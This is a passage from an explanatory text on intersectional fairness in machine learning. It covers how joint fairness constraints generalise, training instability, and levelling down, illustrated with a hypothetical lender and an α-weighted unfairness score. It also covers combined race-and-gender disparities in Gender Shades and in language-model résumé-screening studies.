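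### Whether the gains last on new data

A model can meet a joint limit on its training data but exceed it on new applicants. Němeček and colleagues found moderate violations of this kind when they constrained combinations of attribute values. Constraining the larger class of linear threshold groups usually kept the gaps for combinations within the limit even on new data, but made the model somewhat less accurate. A designer can thus build in a margin by constraining more groups than the policy requires.

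On one of the study's five Californian census datasets, which concerns whether people had moved house, the unconstrained classifier already met the usual limit of 0.01, so the researchers lowered the limit to 0.005 to make the test meaningful. On another dataset, the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues was less accurate than the new method and exceeded the limit even on the training data.

Training can also be unstable. In one run on Communities, Kearns and colleagues protected only the percentages of white and Black residents, so they could check 400 threshold groups directly. At first, communities with many white and few Black residents had the higher false positive rate. By the seventh round, predominantly Black communities had the higher rate, and by the thirteenth the pattern had reversed again. The swings shrank, and after about 1,300 rounds no group's size-weighted gap exceeded 0.0028,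 equivalent to about six communities. On Adult, the same algorithm had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. A designer who stops early should therefore check which group is currently at a disadvantage, since it may not be the one the original model harmed.

Small groups are the least predictable, as the earlier tests by group size showed. In the COMPAS experiment, disparities persisted among the youngest and oldest defendants in some combinations of gender and ethnicity. One of those combinations, men in the "other" ethnic category, had only five people over 65 in the training data.

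### Levelling down

A system can close a gap between groups without helping anyone. Suppose a lender has three possible models and measures how often each approves people who would repay. The four combinations of protected attributes are equally common.

| Approval rate among people who would repay | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Lowest divided by highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
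| Original model | 90% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Levelled down | 66% | 64% | 64% | 60% | 0.91 |
| Levelled up | 90% | 85% | 85% | 75% | 0.83 |

The second model has the best ratio, even though it refuses more good applicants from three of the groups and treats Black women exactly as before. A lender that chose by ratio alone would reject the third model, which approves 15 percentage points more of the Black women who would repay.

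In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) argue that this happens in practice. They benchmarked several popular methods that build fairness into training. Under earlier definitions of intersectional fairness, the methods seemed to make progress, but much of it came from worse results for the best-off group rather than better results for the worst-off. Under the paper's proposed definition, the methods did no better than a simple baseline.

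Their measure, α-Intersectional Fairness, combines relative performance between groups with absolute performance, and it generalises differential fairness. A simplified score shows the idea. Let $m$ be the lowest group's rate, $M$ the highest group's rate, and $\alpha$ a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\text{unfairness} = \alpha\,(1 - m) + (1 - \alpha)\left(1 - \frac{m}{M}\right).$$

The first term measures how badly the worst-off group does, and the second measures how far that group is behind the best-off group. Lower scores are better.

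| Weight α | Original | Levelled down | Levelled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ratio only) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1 (worst-off group only) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The levelled-up model scores best once the weight exceeds about one-third. With equal weights, the levelled-down model still scores better than the original, even though no applicant gained from the change. Only a weight of 1 completely removes this reward for levelling down, but the score then ignores the gap. A combined score is a better guide than a ratio, but the designer should still publish the lowest and highest rates used to calculate it.

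Separate constraints can cause levelling down too, but joint constraints allow it to go further. In the example, women's average rate is 70% and men's is 85%. To reach a ratio of 0.91 between the genders without raising women's rate, the lender would have to cut men's rate to 77%. Under the joint constraint, it would have to cut white men's rate to 66%, because the worst-off combination starts with a lower rate than women as a whole.

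*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes levelling down to mathematical convenience and finds no legal or ethical reason that requires it. It acknowledges that levelling up can be slow and expensive, may need new data and is not always possible. These limits are an obstacle when the rate depends on how well a model predicts. For example, if the lender has little information about Black women's credit histories, changing a penalty in the training code will not provide more.

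A four-fifths limit on selection rates requires every group's rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the lender keeps its overall approval rate at $r$, the highest group's rate is at least $r$, so the limit guarantees every group a rate of at least $0.8r$. The invented lender approves 50% of applicants overall and 35% of Black women. To meet a joint four-fifths limit without approving fewer people in total, it would have to approve at least 40% of Black women.

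The accuracy figures in the earlier table are averages over everyone, so they cannot show which groups fared worse when the gaps narrowed. Results for each group before and after applying a constraint are more useful for deciding whether to adopt it than another point on a curve of accuracy against fairness.

### Combination effects in commercial systems

The best-known measurements of a commercial system by combination are in *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies the gender of a face. They used 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. These were the error rates of IBM's system:

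| Error rate | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 34.7% | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 7.1% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Both | 20.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% |

Separate figures for each attribute would have shown a problem on both, so this is a case of gaps that accumulate. But they would have understated the problem, because a reader who saw only the 20.3% error rate for women would not know that the system was wrong about a third of the time for darker-skinned women.

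Němeček and colleagues describe the disparities between combinations as larger than the sum of the single-attribute disparities. For IBM's system, this is barely true. The gender gap is 14.7 percentage points and the skin-tone gap is 19.2, which add up to 33.9, while lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women differ by 34.4. If all four groups were the same size, the two figures would always be equal, whatever the error rates. Comparing the gender gaps within each skin tone is more informative because it shows a large interaction that the sum does not. The gender gap is 22.7 points among people with darker skin and 6.8 among people with lighter skin.

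More recently, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested language models that rank résumés by similarity to a job description, varying the applicants' names. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. Black men fared worst, at a disadvantage in up to 100% of comparisons.

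*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The models scored about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. Women received higher scores than similarly qualified men, the opposite of the earlier gender result. Black men again received lower scores. The researchers estimated that these biases could change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

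The two studies disagree about which gender the models favour, but both find that the models disadvantage Black men. Reporting results for race and gender separately can understate that disadvantage. Suppose a tool scores white women and Black women two points higher than white men, and Black men two points lower than white men, with equal numbers in each group. Black candidates then score only one point below white candidates on average, but Black men score two points below white men and four below Black women. An employer that relied on the racial average would underestimate Black men's disadvantage by half or more.
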